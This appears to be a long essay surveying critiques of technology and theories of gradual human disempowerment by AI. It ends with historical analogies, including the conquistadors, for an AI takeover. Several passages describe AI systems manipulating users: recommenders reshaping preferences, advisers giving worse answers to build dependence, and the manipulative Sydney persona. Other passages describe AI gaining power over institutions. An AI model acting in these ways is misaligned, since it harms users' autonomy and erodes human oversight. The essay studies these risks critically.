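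According to Loeb, in *From Megatechnic Bribe to Megatechnic Blackmail*, Mumford hoped that people could undo the megamachine by ceasing to believe in it, because it depends on their thinking that it is both irresistible and good for them. Loeb's own addition to the theory suggests that this is too hopeful. He argues that digital companies win people over with a bribe and then keep them by something more like blackmail. Once everyone is on Facebook, a person who has come to dislike it still loses touch with friends by leaving, and one person's departure makes almost no difference to the company.

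### Winner on reverse adaptation

Winner's main contribution was a more precise mechanism, which he called reverse adaptation: people adjust their ends to match the means available. For example, people who want to get around come to want a car, and then need everything that keeps cars running. In a large technical system, hardly anyone follows the usual picture of tool use, in which a person chooses a tool for a goal and checks the result against that goal. Most people deal with only one part of the system, as an employee or a customer, and never compare its results with its original purpose.

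Measurement also reshapes goals. In the 1970s, American university entrance tests were multiple-choice, and an official of the testing organisation reported that teachers saw no reason to require writing if the tests didn't. So the idea of a good education narrowed to what the tests measured. Winner also describes a researcher visiting him to ask about his attitudes to the gas company. He had none, but he formed some while answering the questionnaire. His real concern was that utilities were privately owned, and the form had no place for it.

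Reverse adaptation does not depend on anyone intending harm, and people still make decisions at each step. This makes it a more modest claim than Ellul's and easier to believe. It also explains why people may not notice a loss, since they judge the new arrangement by standards they adopted along with it.

Winner listed remedies that amount to democratic control of design. The people who will live with a technology should help to plan it, non-experts should be able to understand it, and it should be easy to change. People should also regard a design as worse if it makes them more dependent than another would. He doubted these remedies, because existing systems are already in place and nobody knows how to build the alternatives.

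Winner's more original proposal was deliberate dismantling, which he called "epistemological Luddism" after the English textile workers who smashed machines, though he did not want anything smashed. Groups would agree to disconnect from a technology for a while and record what they missed, as one might observe an addict in withdrawal, to learn how the technology had helped and changed them. Trials that pay people to stay off social media are a fairly close modern equivalent.

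### Postman on control by pleasure

The media critic Neil Postman moved the argument from machines to entertainment. In the foreword to *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985), he contrasted two novels. In George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, a state controls people by surveillance and pain. In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, people enjoy the things that control them, and, as Postman put it, "no Big Brother is required to deprive people of their autonomy". Postman thought Americans had watched so carefully for Orwell's danger that they had missed Huxley's.

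Neil Postman objected to television turning every subject into entertainment, including news, politics, religion and teaching, though he saw nothing wrong with entertaining programmes themselves. A report on a massacre lasts a minute and gives way to a commercial, so viewers lose the habit of following an argument or expecting one item to relate to the next. In his account, the form of the medium and people's own taste for it keep them in subjection, without a censor having to hide anything from them.

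Postman did not think Americans would ever give up television. He put what hope he had in media education, in which schools would teach pupils to ask how each medium affects its users. He admitted that this was a desperate answer. It is also an odd one, because he had just argued that television was turning teaching into entertainment too.

None of these writers wanted to stop a particular event, because they didn't think one event was the problem. Each new loom, button or television programme is harmless on its own, and people have good reasons to want it, so the writers would not have thought a law against one invention solved the problem. Butler comes closest to an exception, since he wanted war on the machines to start immediately, but he wanted it fought against every machine ever made, back to the lever.

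### From television to recommendation algorithms

Unlike television, which sends the same programme to millions of people and can't learn from any of them, a recommendation algorithm chooses what each user of a website sees next and can learn from that user. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the AI researcher Stuart Russell argued that an algorithm built to get clicks can do so either by learning what a user likes or by changing the user into someone whose clicks are easier to predict.

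Suppose a man wants to read about politics on half of all days and sport on the others, and an algorithm can't predict which. It offers him one story a day, and he clicks on half of them. It then shows him only angry political stories for 20 days. This annoys him, and his click rate drops to 40%, so the website loses two clicks. But if he ends up wanting politics on 90% of days, the website gains 0.4 clicks a day, so it recovers the loss in five days and is ahead after that. This can happen without the algorithm understanding politics or people, and without anyone at the company intending it. Russell suggested that people with extreme views are more predictable, so the process might push users towards extremes.

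The argument depends on what the algorithm is designed to maximize. If it maximizes only the next click, accepting 20 worse days gains it nothing, though it could still change people by accident. If it maximizes clicks over months, it has the incentive Russell describes. His reasoning alone can't show whether real systems have learned this strategy or whether users are that easy to change.

Russell's algorithm adds to Winner's theory of reverse adaptation, in which people adjust to a technology that does not respond to them. The algorithm actively changes its users, because a changed user is worth more. Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want and keep learning it from them. That would help with a system that has the wrong goal, but a system that learns people's preferences also needs some rule against shaping them. It is hard to say what that rule should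 be, since every news story changes its readers a little.

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, extended the critique to newer AI. In their 2023 talk *The A.I. Dilemma*, they described social media, where simple AI picks posts to hold people's attention, as humanity's first contact with AI, and said humanity had lost. They blamed it for addiction, polarization and shorter attention spans. The second contact, they said, was with AI that writes and talks. They predicted that companies that had competed for attention would now compete for intimacy, since the most profitable chatbot might be the one people feel closest to.

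Harris and Raskin's word "lost" is too strong. Governments can still regulate social media, people can still leave it, and how much of the damage it caused is disputed. Their argument about timing is better. By the time the harm was clear, businesses, politicians and friends all relied on the platforms, which made the platforms much harder to change. Harris and Raskin therefore wanted to slow the public release of new AI systems before the same thing happened again. This proposal is closer to stopping an event than anything in Postman or Mumford, although the event is an ordinary product launch.

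### Is this determinism?

Critics often accuse this tradition of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. The charge is easiest to make against Ellul, who wrote that people may accept or reject technique, but that once they accept it, they necessarily become subject to its laws. Hanks and Hanks, in *From Technological Autonomy to Technological Bluff*, count determinism among his three main theses. Determinism is false as a universal claim. Germany, for example, closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023 after decades of relying on them.

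Winner partly defended Ellul, noting that people in Ellul's account still want, think and decide at every stage. Winner himself preferred the word "somnambulism", or sleepwalking, by which he meant that societies could choose differently but build their technology without asking what kind of life it commits them to. Mumford likewise called his essay a warning, not a prediction.

This reply defends the tradition against the charge but creates another problem. If people were sleepwalking, becoming aware of the danger would be enough to stop them, yet many people have read warnings about social media and kept using it. Loeb's idea of blackmail explains this better, because people who are blackmailed can see the problem clearly and still have no good option on their own.

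### Have people heard all this before?

People have had this fear about nearly every new medium. Eighteenth-century moralists feared that novels would make young readers unfit for real life. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. Similar fears followed about television and then video games. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), by the psychologist Amy Orben, describes how researchers start almost from scratch with each panic, which fades when a newer technology arrives, often before anyone has answered the original question.

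This record is a good reason to distrust alarm as evidence. A society that got through novels and radio without losing its ability to govern itself can probably withstand many other changes. The record also counts against Butler in particular. He declared machine supremacy "simply a question of time" but gave no date, so nothing could prove him wrong.

But a panic may fade because people found that the harm was imaginary or because they got used to it, as Forster's characters got used to the bathwater, so the record is weaker evidence than it seems. Postman would say that television did change politics and that viewers who grew up with it are badly placed to notice. This could be true, but anyone can say the same about any technology, so it needs evidence from outside the theory.

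A stronger reply is that AI, unlike a novel or a radio, can change its output when a person gets bored and could do that person's job. If the danger comes from those abilities, past false alarms about media that lacked them are a poor guide to the risk from AI.

### Subjection or willing use

The hardest objection to this critique is that most people like these technologies and media. They choose them, pay for them and would be angry to lose them. Mumford and Postman treat this enjoyment as part of how people are subjected, so both misery and happiness would confirm their theory. Winner was franker, asking how much servitude to technical means is too much and admitting that the search for criteria had barely begun.

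Some tests for subjection could at least come out either way. One is whether people would choose a technology again after a spell without it. Another is whether they keep using it because they like it or only because everyone else does. For loss of control, the most useful test is whether they could still manage without it. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars, then brought the subject back in 2015 in case satellite navigation failed. Its students presumably use satellite navigation as willingly as anyone else, but they could still navigate without it.

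Keeping up the old skills and equipment costs money every year, though, and brings no return until something goes wrong. A navy can afford that more easily than a company whose competitors have already stopped paying for it.

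## Theory: how institutions could stop serving people

Mumford thought automation would free large organisations from workers who might disobey. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to nearly everything people do for the institutions they live under. Firms need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas depend on people to believe them and pass them on. If AI can fill all these roles better or more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to serve people, even if nobody plans this and no AI system seeks power.

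### The argument in six claims

Kulveit and colleagues build their case from six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep them this way partly by deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, people lose both kinds of influence.
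4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one makes failures in the others worse.
6. If they all drift away from human interests together, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable even to stay alive.

Most of this theory depends on the idea that institutions treat people well because they need them. That idea is hard to test because no society has ever run without human work. Rich democracies treat pensioners rather well even though pensioners do little paid work. But pensioners also vote, own property and have children with jobs, so their treatment is weak evidence of how institutions would treat people if they needed nobody.

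### The economy

Farmers, shippers and baristas help supply a customer's coffee because they want wages, and the customer pays for it with wages from their own job. People steer most of the economy through ordinary choices about what to buy and where to work, without having to organise boycotts or strikes.

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to other ones. A calculator does arithmetic, but somebody still has to know what to calculate. AI may be able to do both. Kulveit and colleagues describe several pressures on firms to use AI instead of people. A firm that waits for human approval is slower than rivals that don't. Training a person takes years, while copying an AI system takes only computing power. Minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes apply to human workers but not to AI. People also stop training for jobs they expect to lose, which leaves fewer candidates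 for firms that would still prefer to hire a person.

In a simplified model based on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. So good wages halfway through the process would be only weak evidence against the theory.

### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a population of competing ideas, including beliefs, customs, songs and recipes. Some ideas spread because they help the people who adopt them, and others spread by exploiting people's weaknesses, as a parasite does. Both kinds have always needed human hosts. This gave helpful ideas an advantage, since they kept their hosts alive and prosperous. It also limited the harm from the worst ideas, because groups that adopted them tended to lose out to other groups. For example, the Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade sex, had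 several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have almost none today.

No idea could keep spreading after it had destroyed everyone who held it, but this limit was always loose. Millions of people have killed or died for ideologies, and a harmful custom can last for centuries if it also has some benefits.

AI could remove even this limit, because AI systems can write a text, choose who sees it, read it themselves and write the next one. An ideology that called for human extinction could then keep spreading no matter how many of its human followers it killed. This removes one thing that would have stopped such an ideology, though it doesn't make one likely to arise.

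AI also affects which ideas spread. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, manipulative character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it and newspapers wrote about them, so Sydney became part of the text used to train later models. Models from other companies, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, then adopted the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but Kulveit and colleagues regard it as an early case of a cultural pattern that spreads because machines can reproduce it easily. Human curiosity clearly caused much of the spread too.

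Speed would be a danger even if AI made only things that people liked. Societies slowly develop habits for living with a new influence, as they did with spam and online radicalisation. The paper calls these habits cultural antibodies. If AI systems tried out thousands of versions of a conspiracy theory and kept the ones that spread best, people might meet the next version before they had learned to resist the last. People would also have good reasons to let AI into their lives. It can offer more patience and affection than most people get from one another, and as with Facebook, people who stay away miss out once everyone else uses it.

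Culture shapes what people want, which creates a problem for this part of the theory that the economic part largely avoids. If AI-made culture changed people's wishes, it might then satisfy the new ones. Kulveit and colleagues answer that how well people fare can still be compared across cultures. That comparison works for starvation or addiction, but less well for a population that is healthy, content and no longer interested in running its own affairs.

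### The state

States depend on people for money, force and the everyday work of applying the law. This has often pushed governments to give people something in return. Authoritarian governments in South Korea and Taiwan needed educated workers, and Kulveit and colleagues count the resulting investment in schooling among the reasons both countries later became democracies. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd.

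AI could weaken each of these ties. A government could fund itself with taxes from AI companies, use automated systems to watch its citizens and break up protests, and have AI draft and interpret its laws. It would have reason to do so, because rival states might do it first and AI officials don't take bribes or form factions.

The best existing evidence comes from rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue. Their governments can use the money to keep the loyalty of the army and the elite, and citizens who pay little tax have less influence over them. But this income doesn't always lead a government to ignore its citizens. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Even the richest oil states still need human soldiers and officials, so none of them is a full test of the theory.

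### Relative and absolute disempowerment

In relative disempowerment, people may live as well as before or better, but their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they lose things they need, possibly including food and freedom.

| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People live well on investments or state payments while AI systems make most of the decisions | AI-run firms outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities |
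| Culture | Human art flourishes in a niche while AI makes most of what people read and watch | Culture becomes incomprehensible to people or works against them |
| State | Elections continue and services improve, but politicians mostly approve what AI systems propose | The state treats people as a risk to manage, under laws they can't understand |

Chin and colleagues describe a similar division by the philosopher Adam Bales. Disenfranchisement means that AI systems play the main part in deciding humanity's future. Incapacitation means that they undermine people's power to get desirable things, and domination means that they actively exercise power over people. Relative disempowerment is disenfranchisement without incapacitation or domination.

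Kulveit and colleagues compare people's loss of influence over culture to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America. Indigenous artists there have better tools and wider audiences than ever, yet their cultures are marginal in the countries around them. The comparison illustrates the result well but not the process, since these peoples lost most of their power through conquest and disease.

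The relative kind is much easier to miss, because incomes, crime rates and public services could all improve while it happened. Whether it would lead to the absolute kind is less clear. Farming accounts for only about 4% of world output, and a far richer economy could feed everyone for a smaller share. People would therefore starve only if whoever or whatever controlled the economy was unwilling to spend even that small share on feeding them.

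### How a loss in one institution spreads

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions can spread harm through their influence on one another. People usually expect that influence to act as a check, as when states regulate markets and public opinion restrains states. But tobacco companies spent decades using their money to influence both laws and attitudes, and companies that profit from replacing people with AI would have similar reasons to do so.

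Using one institution to repair another can also move the weakness instead of removing it. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People can buy food again, but they now depend on the government for their income, while the government no longer depends on their taxes. A president who wanted to cancel an election would have less to fear from them. Similarly, a state that protects people from manipulative AI media gains power over what they see and hear. Giving voters more control over the state would help limit that power, but it would also give more influence to voters whom AI media had already manipulated.

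The process could start well before AI systems can work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first have to compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams win because they are faster, but their work reflects human values less well, such work will make up a growing share of important work.

Mutual influence alone doesn't explain why institutions would get worse. They start out in fairly good condition, and prosperous, well-informed voters can elect governments that keep them prosperous and well informed. According to the theory, the steady advantage of using AI instead of people pushes institutions in the wrong direction. If that advantage turns out to be small, or if people can have it without giving up control, the institutions' influence on each other could keep them healthy.

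### Kasirzadeh's accumulative path

Kasirzadeh describes a path on which AI does more obvious damage. In her scenario, set in 2040, fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power grids, while small laboratories use AI to design deadlier pathogens. People censor themselves because both democratic and authoritarian governments watch them so closely, and AI profiling exposes some of them to unfair treatment. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth.

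Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out, and people who no longer trust any source of news can't agree on what has happened. Governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Civilization may never recover, though a healthier society would probably have survived the same attack.

According to Kasirzadeh, harm on this gradual path comes from many AI systems slowly wearing down parts of society, whereas on the decisive path it comes from one system whose runaway growth affects all of society. Kasirzadeh's scenario still includes a visible break, a blackout that survivors could date. The theory of Kulveit and colleagues needs no such break, so the two predict different warning signs. If society is becoming more fragile, it should take longer to recover from each new shock, which researchers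 could measure. Gradual disempowerment could happen even while recoveries are quick and incomes are rising, so researchers would have to look at who makes the decisions instead.

One objection to the accumulative path is that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. But most economies were growing again within two years, so the pandemic is better evidence that shocks spread than that people can't recover from them. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She answers that the complexity is realistic, and that researchers should monitor and simulate it. That plan is sensible, but she doesn't estimate how much damage would bring society to the point of collapse, so for now the scenario shows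 that such a path is conceivable but not that it is likely.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both theories include only feedback that makes matters worse and none that slows the process, such as public resistance. People have fought back against new technology before. The Luddites smashed textile machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s, and American screenwriters demanded limits on AI in their 2023 strike. Jedlička expects AI to divide people into those who live off it and those who have lost work or independence because of it. Many in the second group would be skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the machine-breakers were. He also doubts that the outcome would be the same everywhere, since the European Union protects workers more than the United States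 does and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tighter control over companies.

Jedlička's criticism is slightly too strong. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss both cultural antibodies and revolution. In their accounts, though, the forces that slow the process always lose, and Jedlička is right that neither account shows they must. His own examples are not very reassuring, because the machine-breakers also lost and strikes work only while employers need the strikers. Resistance would therefore be most likely to succeed early on, when many people would see the least reason for it.

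Jedlička describes one possible result as a "social singularity", a break in society that happens because people expect a technological singularity, whether or not one ever arrives. Beliefs can have such effects in a bank run, where customers who expect a sound bank to fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. But if enough people believed that machines were about to replace them, they might bring in governments that stopped AI development, and the prediction would prove false. A failed revolt could instead strengthen the existing powers. Jedlička doesn't say which outcome is more likely or under what conditions, so his account is hard to test. If he is right, though, even gradual technical progress could lead to a sudden political break.

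Leaving out recovery can also decide the result of a mathematical model. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, simulates governments that keep reacting to visible emergencies, neglect slower dangers and hand more and more decisions to AI. Let $C_t$ be people's capacity to challenge the AI's decisions in year $t$, and $D_t$ the share of decisions they delegate to it. Then

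$$C_{t+1}=C_t\,(1-\delta D_t-\alpha U_t),$$

where $U_t$ is 1 if the capacity goes unused that year and 0 if it doesn't. With $\delta=0.08$ and $\alpha=0.09$, capacity falls below the level from which it can recover after 15 to 20 years. With lower rates this takes 40 to 50 years, and with higher ones 8 to 12.

Sahoo concludes that a point of no return exists whatever the rates are. But the equation guarantees this, because it has no term for training, hiring or reform. Capacity can never rise, and if it keeps shrinking by a steady percentage, it will eventually fall below any threshold. At the middle rates, with full delegation and complete disuse, capacity shrinks by 17% a year, and a yearly gain of 17% from training would cancel the decline.

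The historical check gives the simulation little support. Sahoo reports that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, after adjusting for inflation. He also says the 2007 figure was about 86% of all federal spending, which is impossible, since the government spent well over $2 trillion that year. So the simulation shows what would happen if nobody ever rebuilt lost skills, and its dates are not forecasts.

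### Would aligned AI prevent it?

Some critics doubt that people as a whole would lose power if AI did what its users wanted. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson agrees that culture could become more dangerous once ideas no longer depend on productive people. But he argues that if AI takes every job, profits will still go to companies' human owners, and AI could invest the money for them. If AI systems earned wages, governments could tax them. People with money would still choose which culture to pay for, and others would copy those who were visibly flourishing, not those whom AI had made addicted or miserable. Leaders of states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and act if they were.

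Most people could still lose nearly all their influence in this world, but they would lose it to other people. In notes he calls very rough, Davidson guesses that a world in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of human power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It still matters whether everyone loses power or a few people take it from the rest, and a single measure of human influence could hide the difference. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that their $H_{\text{agency}}$ does not specify how influence is distributed among people, so a world run by ten billionaires might score as well as a democracy.

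*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes corporations run by AI systems and owned by people, and relies on similar defences. Owners would have little reason to let an AI spend the company's assets on its own aims, and voters could ban AI from critical sectors.

In a reply to Davidson, Kulveit argued that aligning each AI system with its developer or user does not align institutions. A ministry's AI would serve the ministry, and the minister may serve the ministry more than control it. The British tax office, for example, still collects money in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. Shareholders could end up in a similar position, especially since their property rights depend on the state enforcing them. If government AI obeyed the president personally, the country would be moving toward dictatorship.

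Davidson asked why the people in charge wouldn't notice this and change the AI's goals. He also asked why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's official aims, such as protecting its people. These are good questions about a single leader with clear goals, but they are less of a problem for Kulveit's view when applied to a parliament or a company with thousands of shareholders, where many people have to agree before anyone can change the AI's instructions.

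A commenter pointed out that English kings did not lose their power quietly, which makes the example of the king look more like the abrupt model. Charles I was executed, Parliament's supporters overthrew James II, and later kings gave up their remaining power knowing what had happened to others. The commenter also saw persuasion as a gentler cause. Aristocrats read Voltaire and other commoners because they were the wittiest writers available, and some came to agree with them. But AI would make witty writing easy to produce. Even if groups that favoured AI rule spent 99 times as much as their opponents, both sides might produce equally entertaining material, and people could choose the side they preferred.

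The underlying disagreement is about competition. Suppose two companies have equally good AI. One tells its AI to make the company as powerful as possible, and the other adds that people must stay in charge. Supporters of the theory expect the first company to win. Critics answer that an obedient AI could compete just as hard for its owners and let them decide later what to do with what it gained, so keeping people in charge would set the company back only once, while researchers made sure the AI was obedient. If this setback made the careful company 10% smaller, it would stay at 90% of its rival's size for good. But if human control made it shrink by 1% a year relative to its rival, it would be down to about 37% of its rival's size after a century and 5% after three. Nobody has measured this disadvantage for AI more capable than people, and it matters more than any of the historical comparisons.

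A law that required every company to keep people in charge would remove the disadvantage. But *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that once people have no leverage of their own, such a law protects them only if its enforcer does, and that the enforcer would be another AI or a constraint built into the AI itself. This argument partly supports Davidson, because alignment would again decide the outcome. However, the AI would have to be aligned with the people the law protects, not just with its owner or operator.

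### Whether people would get honest advice

Davidson's argument also depends on AI advisers telling people things they don't want to hear. He tried to make the best case against his own view and found that case more convincing than he had expected. In the scenario he describes, about 20 leading AI companies compete for customers who like flattery. The companies gradually stop selling AI that is honest about awkward subjects, and they convince themselves that their products are truthful. A minority still wants honest advice, but everyone else takes its warnings as insults. Davidson still thought this unlikely, because AI has to be accurate wherever people can check it, and that accuracy might carry over to other subjects.

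Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, works out when flattery would pay. In his model, an AI can only give advice, and a person follows it a fraction $\varepsilon_t$ of the time. In each round, the AI gives either its most helpful answer or a slightly worse one that makes the person more dependent. If dependence doesn't fade, the worse answer changes the fraction to

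$$\varepsilon_{t+1}=\varepsilon_t+\eta(1-\varepsilon_t).$$

The AI's reward is the person's approval, which rises with dependence. In Oberman's example, $\eta$ is 0.01, and giving the worse answer lowers approval by 0.1 points in that round. If the person starts out fully independent, it then raises approval by 0.01 points in every later round. Points are discounted by 5% for each round of delay, so the AI needs 15 later rounds to come out ahead. Its best strategy is therefore to start building dependence immediately if the conversation has 16 rounds, but never to do so if it has 15. With no limit on length, it would keep building dependence for 64 rounds, until the person followed its advice almost half the time.

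Oberman chose these numbers for illustration, and the result depends heavily on them. If the worse answer lost 0.05 points, seven rounds would be enough, and if it lost 0.2, building dependence would never be worthwhile. More generally, safety tests of single answers can miss a strategy that is worthwhile only over a long relationship.

The person in the model is also unusually passive, because they either obey or ignore the advice and never use it to think of a better plan. A fixed limit on the AI's influence would reduce what this person could lose from then on. But Oberman notes that institutions would have to keep such limits in place, and the people who work in them use AI advisers too.

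## Historical cases and trends: do technology and power shift in jumps?

Supporters of the abrupt model expect a sharp break with the past, while supporters of the gradual model expect current trends to continue. History has many examples of both, so a single example is weak evidence for either model. Counting the breaks and looking at where they occurred is more useful.

### Jumps in technology

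AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) looked for sudden leaps in 38 technological trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It measured each leap by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it came. For example, if a record has been rising by two units a year and after five years somebody beats it by 200 units, that is a hundred years of progress in five, or a discontinuity of 95 years. The group called a discontinuity substantial if it was at least ten years, large if it was at least a hundred, and robust if the new point clearly broke with the earlier trend.

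Twenty of the 38 trends had a substantial discontinuity, and 12 had one that was both large and robust. The atomic bomb produced one of the biggest. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful, doubling about once every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. That increase amounts to about 11 more doublings, which would have taken some 5,600 years at the old pace. AI Impacts' own estimate is about 7,000 years.

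Only ten events caused all the large, robust discontinuities. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, looks at the circumstances of each, and they have little in common:

| Event | What jumped | Years of progress at once | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| First atomic bomb, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 | A new source of energy and huge spending |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | A cable replaced ships |
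| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 | A missile has to be very fast to fly that far at all |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 | One engineer thought it was a good idea |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Planes finally had the range |

Whether a trend jumps depends on what people measure. The 1858 transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Atomic bombs were not clearly a cheaper way to cause an explosion, so a chart of the cost of explosions might have shown no jump in 1945.

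The 1919 flight across the Atlantic is probably the most useful case for thinking about AI. Planes had been getting faster since 1903, but none could cross the ocean until its range reached about 1,600 miles. The first to cross went about four times as fast as the best passenger liner. Steady progress in planes had produced a sudden jump in the speed of ocean crossings, equal to three and a half centuries of progress at the earlier rate. AI abilities could likewise improve steadily until a system can finish a whole job without help, at which point its usefulness, or its danger, would jump.

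### What the base rate says about AI

On average, each trend AI Impacts studied had a large, robust discontinuity about once in a thousand years, and these jumps made up 14% of the trend's total progress. AI Impacts treats these figures as a loose upper bound because it picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps.

Discontinuities were also much more common in features that were not the main point of a product, such as the size of a ship. The 16 such trends averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. This fits Christiano's argument that competition leaves few large gains to find. Nobody was competing to build the largest ship, but many companies are competing to improve the general ability of AI. The study's two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, had no discontinuity equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate.

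So a sudden leap in AI ability would be unusual. But measuring jumps in years of progress sets a very high bar for a fast-moving field. If the length of the tasks that AI can do doubles every four months, ten years of progress is 30 doublings, or a billionfold increase. AI could go from harmless to dangerous without coming near a discontinuity in this sense. AI Impacts (2019) also excludes cases where progress stops for a century and then catches up all at once, although people living through that would call it sudden.

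Changes in the rate of growth are more relevant to an intelligence explosion, and they were fairly common. Fifteen of the 38 trends changed pace sharply at least once, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a discontinuity. After the printing press, for example, book production in western Europe doubled every 43 years instead of every 104. Grace calls the link between discontinuities and changes in growth rate a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a discontinuity in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterward.

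In one of the study's trends, the Royal Navy's largest ships seemed to be heading for a singularity, on a growth curve that reached infinite size in the late 1860s. About ten years before then, Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the *Great Eastern*, which weighed roughly five times as much as any earlier ship. It never filled its holds, ran at a loss for years, and apparently remained the largest ship for about four decades. This is only one case, but it largely fits Ord's expectation that accelerating growth rises fast and then stops at some practical limit.

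### Conquest by a small force

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Two years later he led the final assault on the capital of the Aztecs, whose empire had several million people. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor at their first meeting.

Kokotajlo argued in a 2020 essay for AI Impacts that these conquests are precedents for an AI takeover. He added a third, by the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who had seized key ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513. The invaders had a tiny share of the world's resources and knew little about the places they attacked. They also fought among themselves, and Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him. Their weapons were better than their opponents', but not overwhelmingly so. Kokotajlo guesses, as a non-expert,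 that skill and experience in strategy and diplomacy explain the rest of their success.

He disputes the assumption that nobody can take over the world without first becoming stronger than everyone else combined. Cortés was never that strong. In the final assault he had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies, many of whom resented Aztec rule, and the Spanish later betrayed them. An AI might similarly advise one side in a human conflict and end up ruling through the winners. It would not need a robot army or any new physical technology.

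Smallpox is the biggest problem for the analogy. In Peru, an epidemic had killed the emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, which set off the civil war he exploited. In Mexico, it arrived after Cortés but before the final assault. A defender can reply that the Aztecs outnumbered Cortés's men by roughly 10,000 to one, so even if disease had removed nine-tenths of their strength, the odds would still have been a thousand to one. But a society that loses most of its people also loses commanders and harvests, so its strength may fall much further than its population. Kokotajlo's better answer is Afonso, who had no help from plague, though he captured ports rather than empires.

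Kokotajlo later read more of the history and said in a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, that his overall opinion had not changed. The essay makes it harder to dismiss a takeover just because the attacker starts small. It is less helpful for estimating how likely a takeover is, because an AI's position differs from Cortés's in ways that point in both directions. People can examine an AI before deploying it and can cut off its electricity, which makes a takeover harder for an AI than it was for Cortés. But they may also have spent years putting the AI in charge of their accounts, which makes a takeover easier.

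The Inca conquest was also partly gradual. Pizarro captured the emperor within months, but the Spanish took until 1572 to put down the rebellions and end their own civil wars.

### How aristocracies lost power

The decline of Britain's aristocracy is a precedent for the gradual model. In 1800 landowning families dominated Parliament, the army and the countryside. Parliament started to widen the vote in 1832. The government opened most civil service posts to competitive examination in 1870 and stopped selling army commissions the following year. Cheap American grain then cut the income from farmland. In 1911 the House of Lords lost its veto over most laws. Most of its hereditary members lost their seats in 1999, though many of the landowning families are still rich.

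This history shows that a ruling group can lose its power over generations and stay comfortable throughout. It also fits the mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The British state had needed aristocrats to command regiments and run counties, and it had less reason to favour them once trained professionals could do the work. (Some people use the same analogy to ask whether such a loss would even be bad, which is a separate dispute.)

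The analogy fails here because aristocrats lost power to other people, who needed the same food and housing and wanted laws that protected property in general. A duke could also join the new elite through business or marriage. People might have no such option with AI systems, whose needs could be quite different from theirs.

The aristocrats also knew what was happening. The Lords accepted the 1911 law only after the government threatened to create hundreds of new peers who would vote for it. Aristocrats elsewhere in Europe lost power quickly. France's National Assembly voted in a single night in August 1789 to abolish feudal privileges, and Russia's nobles lost their estates within months of the October Revolution in 1917. So even if people become less useful to institutions very slowly, they could then lose power quickly.

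Neither analogy has a base rate. Kokotajlo denies that he picked only successes, arguing that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. But nobody has listed cases of conquest or ruling classes first and then counted how often power changed hands suddenly. AI Impacts did a similar count for technology.

### AI progress up to late 2026

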